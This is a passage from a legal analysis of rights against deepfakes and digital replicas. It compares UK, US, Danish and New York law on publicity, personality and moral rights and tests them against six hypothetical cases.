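Bosher instead proposes amending the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 to give everyone a right in their voice, image, name and likeness, whether or not the use is commercial. The right would arise automatically, last until 70 years after death and have exceptions such as criticism, review and quotation. Nobody could waive it, because she thinks performers might otherwise have to sign it away to powerful companies. She also worries about employees. Some firms already build "human digital twins", software models of individual workers based on their emails, decisions and habits, and she argues that an employer should not own the right in such a case.

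An unwaivable right can still be licensed. Bosher mentions David Beckham's appearance in nine languages in a malaria campaign, and the singer Randy Travis, who released new music using a clone of his voice after a stroke. Both uses should remain possible. She discusses a statutory payment for any transfer of the right, but a transfer could leave a performer with income and very little control. The proposal would protect people better if it allowed consent to particular uses and ruled out selling the right as a whole.

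Her list of protected attributes does not mention words, but a fabricated quotation uses the person's name, so a court could bring it within the right. The exception for quotation should not prevent this, because the person never said the words. Still, judges might be unsure whether a right designed for deepfakes applies to plain text. A short clause on falsely attributed statements would settle this.

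Reform has so far concentrated on sexual images. Creating an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent became an offence on 6 February 2026. The government also asked, in a consultation on AI and copyright, whether people have enough control over the use of their image and voice, but it had not published the responses when Bosher's article appeared in March 2026. A parliamentary committee called for image rights, and the performers' union Equity reported that 93% of its members wanted new protection. Google described a personality right as a threat to free expression, while OpenAI said existing British law could already deal with unauthorised replicas and suggested targeted legislation for any gaps.

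Benabou objects to placing such a right within intellectual property. She argues that nobody invests effort in having a face, so there is nothing for a monopoly to reward, and that parents might sell their children's likenesses. She also doubts anyone would dare photograph an event with ten thousand people if each of them owned their image. Her strongest argument is that someone who owns an intellectual property right can authorise a fake without telling the public, which makes ownership a poor tool against false beliefs.

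The example of the crowd photograph raises a fair objection to Bosher's draft, which covers more than synthetic or falsified portrayals. A right limited to misrepresentation would avoid the objection, because an ordinary photograph does not show anyone doing something they did not do.

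## Publicity rights as property

Many American states have for decades treated a person's face or voice as intellectual property, an approach Benabou warns against. People there can license the use of their identity much as an author licenses a book, and in some states they can sell it. The right of publicity began as a branch of privacy law, and a dispute between two chewing-gum companies made it transferable.

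### From privacy to publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared without her consent on about 25,000 flour advertisements. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the state legislature prohibited using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute survives as sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Lawyers understood it as protecting privacy and feelings, which a person cannot transfer to someone else.

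Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell its gum. Its rival Topps then obtained the same permission from some of the same players. When Haelan sued, Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, and that such a promise gave Haelan no claim against another company.

In *Haelan Laboratories v Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), Judge Jerome Frank of the Second Circuit held that people have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, separate from privacy, and that they can grant someone else an exclusive licence to it. He called this a "right of publicity". He thought actors and ball players seldom minded seeing their faces in advertisements but would mind very much if they could not charge for it. He did not care whether the right was called property, since to him the word meant only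 that courts would enforce a claim worth money.

Frank was interpreting New York law, but New York's highest court disagreed with him in 1984, when it held that the statute was the state's only protection of this kind. By then other states had adopted his idea. The language of property was older than his decision. Rothman cites an 1894 federal case that recognised a person's property right in their own portrait. Frank's innovation was to let a company acquire the right and enforce it against strangers.

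The holder of a property-style right can license it or, in some places, sell it, and the licensee or buyer may be able to enforce it. Courts usually value a violation by what a licence would have cost or what the defendant earned. By that measure, a film star's voice is worth a great deal, while a retired bus driver's is worth almost nothing.

### Four interests under one name

In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman argue that courts have used the right of publicity to protect four different interests, and that free speech limits this protection more for some interests than for others.

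One interest that publicity rights protect is the value of a performance. Hugo Zacchini performed by being shot from a cannon into a net, and a television station showed his entire act, about 15 seconds long, on the news. In 1977 the US Supreme Court let him claim compensation, partly because people who had seen the act on television had less reason to buy a ticket. Protecting this interest is close to copyright, because it gives performers a financial reason to perform.

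Publicity rights protect the commercial value of identity, meaning the power of a name or face to sell things. Tom Hanks has this kind of claim over the fake dental plan advertisement that used his likeness in 2023. The harm is lost endorsement deals, lower fees and a less valuable name.

Post and Rothman treat control, a person's ability to decide how others use their identity, as a separate interest. An actor who refuses all advertising work loses control when a synthetic version of her appears in an advertisement, even if the advertisement raises her market price. They also identify an interest in dignity, which concerns portrayals that degrade a person, such as sexual deepfakes.

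Property rights are well suited to protecting performance and commercial value, because money can replace them, but poorly suited to protecting control. A singer who sells the commercial value of her voice receives something equivalent, but if she sells control of her voice, she loses what the right was meant to protect. Most of the misrepresentations discussed so far, from Eppler's alleged remark to the video of Begoña Gómez, mainly concern control or dignity.

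### Tennessee and the Copyright Office

The copyright that could be used against a replica often belongs to somebody other than the person depicted. Ginsburg and Austin imagine a deepfake of Taylor Swift made from photographs. The photographer owns the copyright in each picture unless Swift has bought it. A photographer who released a picture under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form of public permission, may have allowed the deepfake without meaning to. The licence forbids users to suggest that the photographer endorses the result, but it doesn't stop them from suggesting that Swift does.

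Rothman traces the recent demands for new laws partly to "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It became a hit, and people took it for a genuine release. Tennessee, the centre of the country music business, passed its ELVIS Act the following year. The act gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. A simulated voice counts as the person's own if listeners can readily identify it, which avoids the difficulty Pavis found with performers' rights.

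The Act also covers anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company that has an exclusive contract with a singer can bring a claim over the singer's voice. As Rothman notes, the rights are "freely assignable", so a young singer could apparently sell the rights to her voice outright, and the buyer could then decide what it is used to sing.

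The US Copyright Office was more cautious in its July 2024 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*. It saw an urgent need for a federal law that would protect everyone, whether or not their identity had commercial value. But it recommended letting living people license the right, not sell it, and suggested limiting licences to five or ten years. Only someone who distributed a replica, with actual knowledge that it was an unauthorised replica of a real person, would be liable. The Office also wanted states to be able to offer stronger protection.

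### Voice clones in *Lehrman v Lovo*

An old New York statute has proved useful to Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors who are suing Lovo for selling clones of their voices. They say they were paid $1,200 and $400 for the recordings.

In July 2025 a federal judge, J. Paul Oetken, dismissed the actors' claims under the Lanham Act. He also dismissed most of their copyright claims, because the clones produced new sounds. He allowed their claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, under the state's consumer-protection law, and for breach of contract. He also allowed a narrower copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings. He has not decided whether the actors' account is true, because a court assumes it is at this stage.

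Lehrman and Sage's most direct claim over the cloning of their voices thus came from the statute passed after Abigail Roberson's defeat, which New York's courts treat as a privacy law. It required that the defendant had used their voices for trade, as Lovo had, but not that they held a right they could sell. It would offer little to someone whose voice a stranger cloned out of malice and shared for free. A similar suit by voice actors against the cloning company ElevenLabs ended in a settlement in November 2025, without a ruling.

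### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, members of Congress introduced the latest version on 20 May 2026, the fourth in about three years. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is to "protect intellectual property rights in the voice and visual likeness of individuals".

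The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act defined a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the trade association of the American adult-entertainment industry, describes the current definition in similar terms. The replica must show the person in something they did not appear in, or materially alter a real performance.

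This definition does not require deception, so a replica can qualify even if everyone knows it is synthetic. It also does not cover words alone. If a chatbot invents a quotation and attributes it to an economist, the Act would not apply, because the chatbot has used the economist's name but has not reproduced their voice or face.

According to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, the right would belong to every individual, famous or not. The Free Speech Coalition says a licence would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses specifically, and it could last no more than ten years during the person's life. The 2025 version also let living people license the right but not sell it. Licences for minors needed a court's approval and ended when the minor turned 18. After death the right would pass to heirs.

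**Liability and exceptions.** Anyone who distributes an unauthorised replica could be liable, as could a platform that hosts one knowing it is unauthorised, according to the sponsors' summary, published by Senator Blackburn's office as *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts a platform's maximum liability at $750,000 per work. The 2025 version exempted news, documentary and biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, but not documentaries that gave a false impression of being authentic. The 2026 version adds an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions.

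Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed. The 2025 version would have required a platform, after receiving a notice from that person, to remove the replica and later uploads that matched its "digital fingerprint". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines this fingerprint as an identifier so specific that a false match is practically impossible. Such strict matching protects innocent uploads, but it would probably miss a new clip made with the same cloned voice, so the person would have to send another notice. The 2026 version lets uploaders file a counter-notice if they think a removal was wrong.

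The sponsors' summary also says that the Act would override future state laws on digital replicas, so Tennessee could presumably keep its law but other states could not copy it. The Copyright Office had recommended letting states provide additional protection.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. It has been on the Senate's calendar since 24 June and has eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Galindo (2026) reports in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* that Congress had not passed the bill by 21 November, when Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, published an essay urging it to do so. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

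### Denmark's copyright bill

Denmark's government also wants to add protection against digital replicas to copyright law, mainly so that platforms will remove replicas faster. In June 2025 nine parties agreed on two additions to the Copyright Act, according to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry. One would protect everybody against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as face and voice, and the other would protect artists against imitations of their performances.

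Denmark's proposed deepfake law has been delayed. A July 2025 draft set a start date of 31 March 2026, and a later draft moved it to July. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) notes that Denmark notified the draft to the European Commission, which sent comments on 3 February. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) was already calling it a law on 7 December, but no reports of a final vote had appeared by then, so its adoption and final terms remain unconfirmed.

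The Danish bill would prohibit sharing a realistic imitation of a person without their consent. In the 2025 draft in the records of the Danish parliament, Folketinget, the general protection also covers foreign nationals, while the artists' protection is limited to citizens and residents of the European Economic Area. The October bill still allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

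The case for the bill depends on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to have a procedure for reporting illegal content but leaves it largely to other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. Anyone who reports a post has to explain precisely why it breaks the law, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) presents the Danish draft as a clearer legal basis for such reports. At present, a Dane who finds a fake video of herself may have to argue about privacy, honour or data protection, each of which involves weighing interests. Under the bill, she could write that the video is a realistic imitation of her and that she did not consent, which a moderator can check much more quickly. A claim of satire would still need judgement. Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and would leave disputes over satire to the courts.

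Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that she found this deeply intrusive even if the video said at the end that it was satire. Her complaint resembles de Ruiter's argument that people have a claim over their own face whether or not anyone is deceived.

The 2025 draft provided civil remedies but no criminal penalties, and the injured person had to sue. According to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, artists could claim compensation under copyright rules, and courts could order the removal of imitations of anyone. Using a platform's reporting button is free, so for most people it would matter far more than a lawsuit.

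The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz thinks the Danish bill and a similar Dutch one have, in the words of his article's title, the "right idea, wrong legal framework". In October 2025 a member of the Danish parliament took up his criticism and asked the minister why a law meant to stop sharing should be part of copyright law, which traditionally encourages sharing through licences and payment (Folketinget, 2025). Melián Pérez and Herrerías Castro object that the bill turns identity into a commodity, a worry that Benabou shares.

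This objection seems stronger against Tennessee's law than against Denmark's. The Danish protection depends on consent, covers people whose faces nobody would pay for, and leaves room for satire. In substance it is close to a personality right, like the one Manfred Lehmann relied on in Berlin, and copyright mainly makes removal faster. But classifying it as copyright could still influence later decisions. If judges and lawyers come to see a face as one more thing copyright protects, they may find it natural to let a person sign away its use for decades.

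### Consent, income and enforcement

Property-style rights do have advantages. Requiring licences to be written and to name the intended uses would help in disputes like Lovo's, where a person agreed to one use and a company went on to others. The company could not claim permission for a use the licence didn't cover.

Publicity rights also let people earn money from replicas that they want to exist. Rothman's examples include YouTube's Dream Track tool, which used the voices of Charlie Puth and at least eight other artists with their permission. Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, has partnered with Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow to offer users clones of their voices. Eminem danced with a younger replica of himself in a music video. Without some legal control over their voices, performers would have much less to bargain with, because anyone could clone them without permission.

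Damages are another advantage, provided they do not depend entirely on market value. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act let people choose a fixed sum, $5,000 per work where an individual was liable, so even a person with no licensing income could recover something. German courts can also award money for injuries to personality, as in *Soraya*, but only in serious cases.

A transferable right gives the companies that buy it a reason to enforce it. A record label that has bought the right to a singer's voice has lawyers and software for finding copies, and it will probably remove more fakes than the singer could on her own. But the label will enforce the right in its own interest, and it may want to make replicas of her voice itself.

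### Who benefits

Rothman's main criticism is that a law can make a replica lawful even though the person in it never approved that particular use. Her taxonomy puts such replicas in a separate category, "deceptively-authorized". The NO FAKES Act of 2025 allowed ten-year licences with limits she considers insufficient, and it let an "authorized representative" approve a replica without consulting the person. She worries particularly about aspiring actors, recording artists, models, student athletes and children, who may sign any agreement that lets them start a career.

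A time limit on a licence may also protect people less than it seems to, because the recordings and films made under the licence still exist after it expires, and someone owns the copyright in them. In *Laws v Sony Music* (2006), a singer objected to the use of her recording in a new song. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal copyright law displaced her state publicity claim because the copyright owner had licensed the recording. The band No Doubt had more success against the video-game company Activision in 2010, because the company had used the band's digital likenesses in ways that went beyond their contract. Rothman fears that companies could similarly keep using a replica after the licence ends, though whether a replica is itself copyrightable is still unsettled.

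The bill is much stricter than Tennessee's law, and its limits on licences largely follow the Copyright Office's advice. Its requirement to describe the intended uses could protect people well if courts interpret it strictly. But if courts accept a description such as "any film, advertisement or recording" as specific enough, a young actor could lose control of her likeness for ten years with one signature. A safer rule would require her approval for each use, which would make replicas less profitable for the licence holder.

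Ginsburg and Austin find three aims in the sponsors' case for the bill: preventing deception, giving people control over their faces and voices, and encouraging innovation in AI. Their broader complaint is that the bill generally favours innovation at the expense of the other two. They note that its backers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and publishers, and that its attention to AI developers' interests won over OpenAI and IBM. S&P Global (2026) describes a similar alliance of Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology companies behind the current version.

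A performers' union has good reasons to want such a bill, but the people most likely to suffer from a fake without being able to sue have little organised influence on the drafting. Ginsburg and Austin see little concern in the bill for less well-known victims. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) likewise argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill does not target the real privacy harms of replicas and would add another layer of internet censorship. The sponsors' listed changes for 2026 (the counter-notice, the exemption for libraries and researchers, and technical fixes for music streaming) answer some of the worries about speech but do little for a private person who cannot afford a lawyer.

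The audience gets even less protection. Ginsburg and Austin say that the 2025 bill scarcely addresses the public's interest in knowing what is synthetic, and Rothman complains that recent legislation sometimes encourages deceptive replicas by letting someone license them. If a singer's label lawfully approves a new song in her cloned voice and releases it as her own performance, the NO FAKES Act gives her fans no claim, because the right it creates belongs to the singer and those she has licensed.

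## Which right describes the harm: six test cases

If a record label passes off a cloned performance as a singer's own, the singer and her fans have different complaints. Rothman separates them by asking whether the person depicted in a deepfake authorised it and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording. If the person agreed and nobody is fooled, Rothman regards the deepfake as presumptively harmless, even though it may take work from other performers.

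She sorts deepfakes into four kinds. An unauthorised deepfake depicts someone who never agreed to it, whether or not anyone believes it. An authorised one has the person's consent but may still fool the audience. A deceptively authorised one is legally permitted, though the person never knowingly agreed to that use, often because somebody else controls the rights. A fictional one depicts no real person, as with the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. None of the six test cases is fictional in this sense, because such a deepfake can mislead viewers but cannot misrepresent a real person.

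Rothman's definition covers images, sounds and performances, but not written quotations. Her questions work for text too, if "authentic" means that the named person really said or wrote the words. The answers show who is harmed, but not who can sue.

### The economist's quotation

The economist never agreed to the quotation, and the user who reads it will probably believe it. The right against false attribution describes this complaint almost exactly, but the economist would probably still lose under section 84 because a single bland sentence is unlikely to be a "work".

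The other rights fit this case less well. Nobody altered anything the economist wrote, so the integrity right does not apply. The sentence is too mild for defamation, and the chatbot did not use the economist's name to sell anything, which rules out most publicity claims. The economist's best chance is in Germany, if a court accepts that a quotation can impair someone's self-defined image even when it fits their published views. An Italian court would probably find no harm to the economist's identity.

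If the chatbot had invented an admission of fraud instead, defamation would apply, and the economist would have a second, more serious complaint. The original complaint would remain, because the economist said neither sentence. Defamation law addresses the damage a false quotation does, so it does not explain what is wrong with a harmless one.

### The actor's labelled scene

The actor did not authorise the video, but viewers who understand its label do not think she played the scene. She therefore has no claim for false attribution and probably none in defamation. The integrity right would help only if the maker had altered a scene she really played, and even then the label would make it harder to show that the change had damaged her reputation.

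A personality right that depends on consent fits her complaint much better, subject to exceptions such as satire. Some American publicity laws would also cover the video. As Rothman explains, California's common law applies when someone uses a person's identity without consent for their own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and injury results. Tennessee's act applies to anyone who makes a person's likeness available to the public knowing the person did not authorise it. In New York, the actor would have to show that the video used her likeness for advertising or trade.

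Publicity law would give her a claim based on a lost fee, which is slightly odd because she would have refused the scene at any price. She objects to the use of her face, which is the wrong de Ruiter describes.

The label may also leave viewers with the false belief that she approved the scene, since some actors do agree to synthetic versions of themselves, as Tom Hanks and Robin Wright did for the 2024 film *Here*. Adding that she had not agreed would correct that belief, but she would still object to the video.

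### The novelist's name

Publicity rights describe the novelist's case well. The editing service uses his name to attract customers, and he could have charged for that. Almost every American state recognises some claim of this kind, and according to Rothman no state has rejected one for living people.

He would struggle to show damage to his reputation because the advice is competent, and the integrity right does not apply because the service has not altered any of his books. If customers think he wrote the advice, he also has a good claim for false attribution, since a page of editing notes is long enough to be a work. If they know software wrote it but think he approved the service, he needs a claim about endorsement, such as passing off or an American trademark claim.

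These are two separate wrongs. If the company paid him the usual fee afterwards, that would cover most of his financial loss, but the advice would still have been falsely attributed to him. If it had instead told customers clearly that he had nothing to do with the advice, there would have been no false attribution, but it would still have been using his name to attract business.

### The private person's voice

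Listeners who know a private person will probably believe an unauthorised recording in that person's cloned voice. A personality right in one's voice, like the one the Berlin court recognised for Manfred Lehmann, describes this harm without requiring the person to be famous or to have a market for their voice. False attribution could also apply in Britain if the cloned voice delivers a speech long enough to be a work. Defamation depends on whether the words are damaging. The integrity right does not apply, because the person has given no performance.

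Publicity rights vary most in this case. New York's statute would not cover a recording shared for free, but Tennessee's would if the person sharing it knew it was unauthorised, and California's common law might. But Rothman points out that ordinary people may find damages hard to prove, and that not every state offers fixed damages or payment of legal fees. California created both in 1971 so that people who were not celebrities could afford to sue, but only for uses in products or advertising. Lawyers may therefore not find a private person's claim worth taking.

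Criminals have also used cloned voices to persuade people that a relative is in danger and needs money. Fraud law protects the person who paid. The relative has lost no money, but the criminals have used a copy of their voice to say things they never said.

### The politician's approved speech

None of the rights gives the politician a claim, because she approved the video. The speech is not falsely attributed to her in the usual sense, since politicians regularly deliver words that somebody else wrote, and she adopted the text as her own by approving it. But the video falsely shows her delivering the speech, and a voter might reasonably care whether a candidate can still deliver one.

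Any complaint therefore belongs to the voters. Rothman thinks the law should deal with deceptive deepfakes even when they are authorised, because they can harm the public as much as unauthorised ones. Publicity laws generally allow them if the holder of the right has given permission.

New York has started to protect audiences in one narrow area. Since 9 June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose synthetic performers, according to the law firm MSK's alert *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and viewers cannot sue. The rule covers only commercial advertisements and only synthetic performers that nobody would recognise as a real performer. It therefore does not require a political campaign to disclose a synthetic version of its own candidate.

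### The dead singer's new song

The heirs gave the record company legal permission, but the singer never heard the song. Rothman discusses replicas of the dead alongside deceptively authorised deepfakes, but notes that death changes the implications.

The singer is dead, and those who inherited the right to object on her behalf have approved the song. British and American law do not allow defamation claims for the dead. German law protects them against grave distortion, but an inoffensive song probably doesn't qualify. The company has not altered any of her recordings or credited her as the songwriter. If it says clearly that the vocals are synthetic, listeners have no grounds for complaint either.

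The table summarises these results. "Yes" means that the person depicted or named would probably have a claim in at least one legal system that recognises the right.

| Case | Authorised? | Deceptive? | False attribution | Integrity | Personality right | Defamation | Publicity right | Best description of the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist's quotation | No | Yes | Right idea, but probably no "work" | No | Probably in Germany, doubtful in Italy | No | Very unlikely | False attribution |
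| Actor's labelled scene | No | Only if viewers think she approved | No | Only if based on a real scene | Yes | No | In some states | Personality right |
| Novelist's name | No | Yes | Yes, if users think he wrote the advice | No | Yes | No | Yes | Publicity right and false attribution |
| Private person's voice | No | Yes | Only if the speech is long enough | No | Yes | Only if the words are damaging | In some states | Personality right |
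| Politician's speech | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | None; the voters are misled |
| Dead singer's song | By the heirs | Depends on how the company presents it | No | No | Only for grave distortion, in some countries | No | The heirs hold it and used it | None, unless her own wishes count |

### Changing one fact at a time

Some legal requirements affect whether a person wins without changing what the person is complaining about. If the chatbot had invented a whole article instead of one sentence, the economist would have a good claim under section 84. The article would do more damage, but the complaint would be the same. If a car dealer used the private person's cloned voice in an advertisement, the person would gain a claim in New York. The dealer's profit is a good reason to award more money, but the person had the same reason to object before anyone profited.

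Deception is a separate harm. If somebody removes the label from the actor's video, viewers may believe that she played the scene. She then has a new complaint, that people hold a false belief about what she did, and the deceived viewers have a complaint too. A law that ignores deception treats the labelled and unlabelled videos alike, although the unlabelled one is clearly worse.

The property approach differs from the others when the right has been sold. Suppose the novelist had sold all rights in his name to the editing service ten years earlier. In Tennessee, where such rights are freely assignable, he would apparently have no publicity claim, even though he did not write the advice. In Britain, where moral rights are not assignable, the sale would not transfer his right against false attribution, although he could have waived it in writing. In France, moral rights are perpetual and inalienable,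 as Bambauer and Woods (2024) point out in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*.

The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* quotes Rothman's objection to draft American bills that would let a company permanently own someone's name, voice and likeness. She argues that permanent ownership "violates our fundamental and constitutional right to liberty". The misrepresentations in the test cases give a further reason for her view, because buying the income from a person's voice doesn't make it true that the person spoke.

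### Inheriting a voice

Heirs can sell a publicity right they inherit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) keeps a clause that makes rights in a dead person's identity "freely transferable or descendible", so the buyer can also resell them. If a will does not mention these rights, they pass with whatever is left of the estate.

These rights mostly protect people whose identities made money. New York's rule on digital replicas covers only dead people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. California's covers only dead people whose identities had commercial value when they died, so neither rule prohibits replicas of dead private people.

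The act also changed the role of deception. New York's earlier rule, in force since 2021, made an unauthorised replica unlawful only if the public was likely to think the rights holders had authorised it. A producer could avoid liability by stating prominently in the credits and related advertisements that they had not. The rule also applied only to fictional characters in scripted audiovisual works and to live musical performances, so it did not cover a studio recording of a new song.

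Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 11 December 2025. It extends to sound recordings and removes both the deception test and the disclaimer defence. However, the person using the replica must know that it is one and that the right holder has not authorised it. A successful claimant receives at least $2,000, plus any profits that the compensation doesn't cover. SAG-AFTRA (2025) had urged Hochul to sign the bill, which it described as banning such replicas "without prior consent".

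In practice, the consent that counts comes from the heirs or whoever bought the rights. New York's old test did not protect listeners very well, because it concerned whether they believed the replica was authorized. If the heirs had agreed to it, it did not matter that the audience took it for an old recording. Removing the test gave heirs more control without protecting listeners any better. But it did close a real gap, since a disclaimer does not help a family that does not want the replica to exist.

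Moral rights that pass to heirs work differently because they are mainly rights to object. In 1991 France's Cour de cassation allowed the children of the American film director John Huston to object to a colourised version of his film *The Asphalt Jungle*. The American company that owned the copyright had approved the colouring, but the children's moral right was not an asset it could have acquired with the film.

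Unlike Huston's children, who wanted to stop the film, the singer's heirs want to release the song. A moral right would not protect her from them, because they would be the ones enforcing it. They might be sincere, and she might have loved the song. But if she had left written instructions against any such use, their approval would seem a poor substitute for hers.

New York's act offers a partial solution for people who plan ahead. A singer can leave her rights to a trust and bind its trustees to follow her instructions. For everyone else, Rothman suggests that lawmakers consider who should be able to approve replicas of the dead, for how long, and whether to follow the dead person's known wishes. She also thinks any right after death is better understood as a new right than as inherited property. It could then be based on the interests of living people who worry about what others will do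 with their voices, and of relatives whom a replica may distress.

The current market relies on the property approach. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, holds rights or licences covering the voices of dead people including Judy Garland, Maya Angelou, Amelia Earhart and Mark Twain. No recording of Twain's voice is known to survive, so the clone of his voice can only be a guess.

### The case for moral rights

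Moral rights have a major advantage in describing misrepresentation, because the right against false attribution makes it wrong to attribute words to someone who did not say or write them, regardless of who the person is or what the words would have been worth. This right describes the harm to the economist and the private person, and half of the harm to the novelist.

Moral rights also help against deceptively authorised fakes, because a company that relies on a broad contract from years earlier has not acquired those rights. They help less in Britain, where the company can ask for a waiver in the same contract.

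The table also shows that the integrity right adds little. It would help only the actor, and only if the maker had altered a scene she really played. Most of the test cases involve new words or scenes, so the claim that moral rights explain the harm of synthetic media depends almost entirely on the right against false attribution.

Moral rights also do little to address lost income. "Heart on My Sleeve" drew more than 11 million views. Universal, the record label of Drake and The Weeknd, complained that the song denied the artists payment, although Bambauer and Woods think the label also objected to the association with a song that neither artist made. A successful claim for false attribution would require the song's publisher to tell listeners that Drake was not singing. The song could then keep making money by sounding like him. The publicity right would give him a share of that money or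 a way to stop the song from earning it.

Purely economic accounts face the opposite objection. In slides from a talk, the legal scholar Michael Goodyear argues that economic approaches cannot address injuries to dignity, and that deepfakes affect everyone, not only the rich and famous. The novelist needs both kinds of protection, but the private person would gain very little from a right to licence fees.

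Neither account covers the politician's video. It is simpler to accept that voters have their own interest in knowing what they are watching than to extend moral rights to cover it. Arguing that she has a duty to represent herself truthfully would turn her right into an obligation.

### What Congress might enact

A right that describes a harm well may still have little chance of becoming law. Bambauer and Woods argue that American attempts to create moral rights over AI-generated works will almost certainly fail, because Congress and the courts have resisted moral rights throughout the country's history. They count the NO FAKES Act among these attempts because they think it protects attribution and integrity at its core.

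Much of their evidence comes from film. In 1988 Congress created a National Film Registry and required distributors to label materially altered versions of the listed films, including colourised ones, with a statement that the original makers had not taken part. Congress repealed the labelling rule four years later, although the head of the Copyright Office had recommended stronger moral rights for films. In 2005 Congress allowed companies to offer technology that cuts offensive material from films during private home viewing. Directors were already suing a company that sold edited copies, and they won.

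American rules on authorship are a further obstacle. The employer counts as the author of what employees create at work, so employees have no moral rights in it. Courts have also been reluctant to recognise several authors of one film, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a director's contribution to a film was not a separate work with its own copyright. If directors struggle to qualify as authors, the actor in the test case could expect little from a new American moral right that belonged only to authors. Bambauer and Woods note that Britain and France give film-makers moral rights while letting companies own the copyright, so a film industry does not seem to need the American rules.

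Their history is persuasive about moral rights for authors, but less so about protection against replicas. One of their own examples also counts against their argument, because it suggests that performers can win in Congress when enough people notice. In 1999 a congressional staff member quietly added sound recordings to the kinds of commissioned work for which the commissioning company counts as the author. The record industry's trade association had asked for the change and later hired him. Recording artists and their fans protested, and Congress reversed the change.

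Bambauer and Woods first made their forecast in April 2024. The NO FAKES Act has since cleared its Senate committee, which is further than they might have expected. But on 30 September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The article describes a long-running dispute over AI regulation between Cruz and the bill's Republican sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, so his block is weak evidence of hostility to moral rights in particular.

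Bambauer and Woods advise reformers to argue from consequences, such as incentives to create, because appeals to creators' natural rights do not work in the United States. There is some evidence for the economic argument, since some musicians would apparently give up part of their economic rights in return for guaranteed credit. Bambauer and Woods also recommend using trademark law, which they think still has room for attribution claims after *Dastar*. They think that if courts refuse such claims, Congress would more readily make a small change to the Lanham Act than create a new right in copyright law.

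Trademark law would help with few of the test cases. Rothman explains that trademark claims usually belong to people who sell goods or services associated with their identity, and that they concern confusion about source or sponsorship. They do not depend on whether the public mistook a fake for an authentic recording. The novelist would have a good claim, the actor might have one if viewers thought she had approved the video, and the private person would have none.

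Arguing only in terms of money also carries a risk. If Congress justified a right by the income it protects, courts could reasonably measure every injury by lost income and allow people to sell the right. The law could then do less for people whose names have no commercial value.

Other American scholars are more willing to argue for attribution directly. In a 2025 abstract, Geddes suggested trademark law as a convenient way around American hostility to moral rights, much as Bambauer and Woods do. In the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Geddes (2026) proposes that Congress strengthen attribution rights for existing creators. Geddes notes that people who want narrower copyright have long supported attribution because it protects authors without giving them more control over what others create. The proposal could therefore attract supporters whom a new property right would deter. Catanzaro goes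 further, arguing that moral rights should become the focus of copyright law because the profit motive matters less as machines make content cheaper.

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act have combined the two kinds of argument. The bill calls the protection intellectual property, as Bambauer and Woods would advise. But Senator Blackburn's statement after the committee vote was about scammers and online predators who exploit people's voices and likenesses "without permission" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Her argument is about consent, and it covers people with nothing to license.

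So legislators can call a right property and still give it many features of a personality right, such as protection for everyone and a ban on outright sale. Such a law would give the private person a usable claim, and probably the actor too. The economist, whose voice and face nobody copied, would gain nothing from it or from a small change to the Lanham Act.

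## Parody, fiction and reporting: limits on any such right

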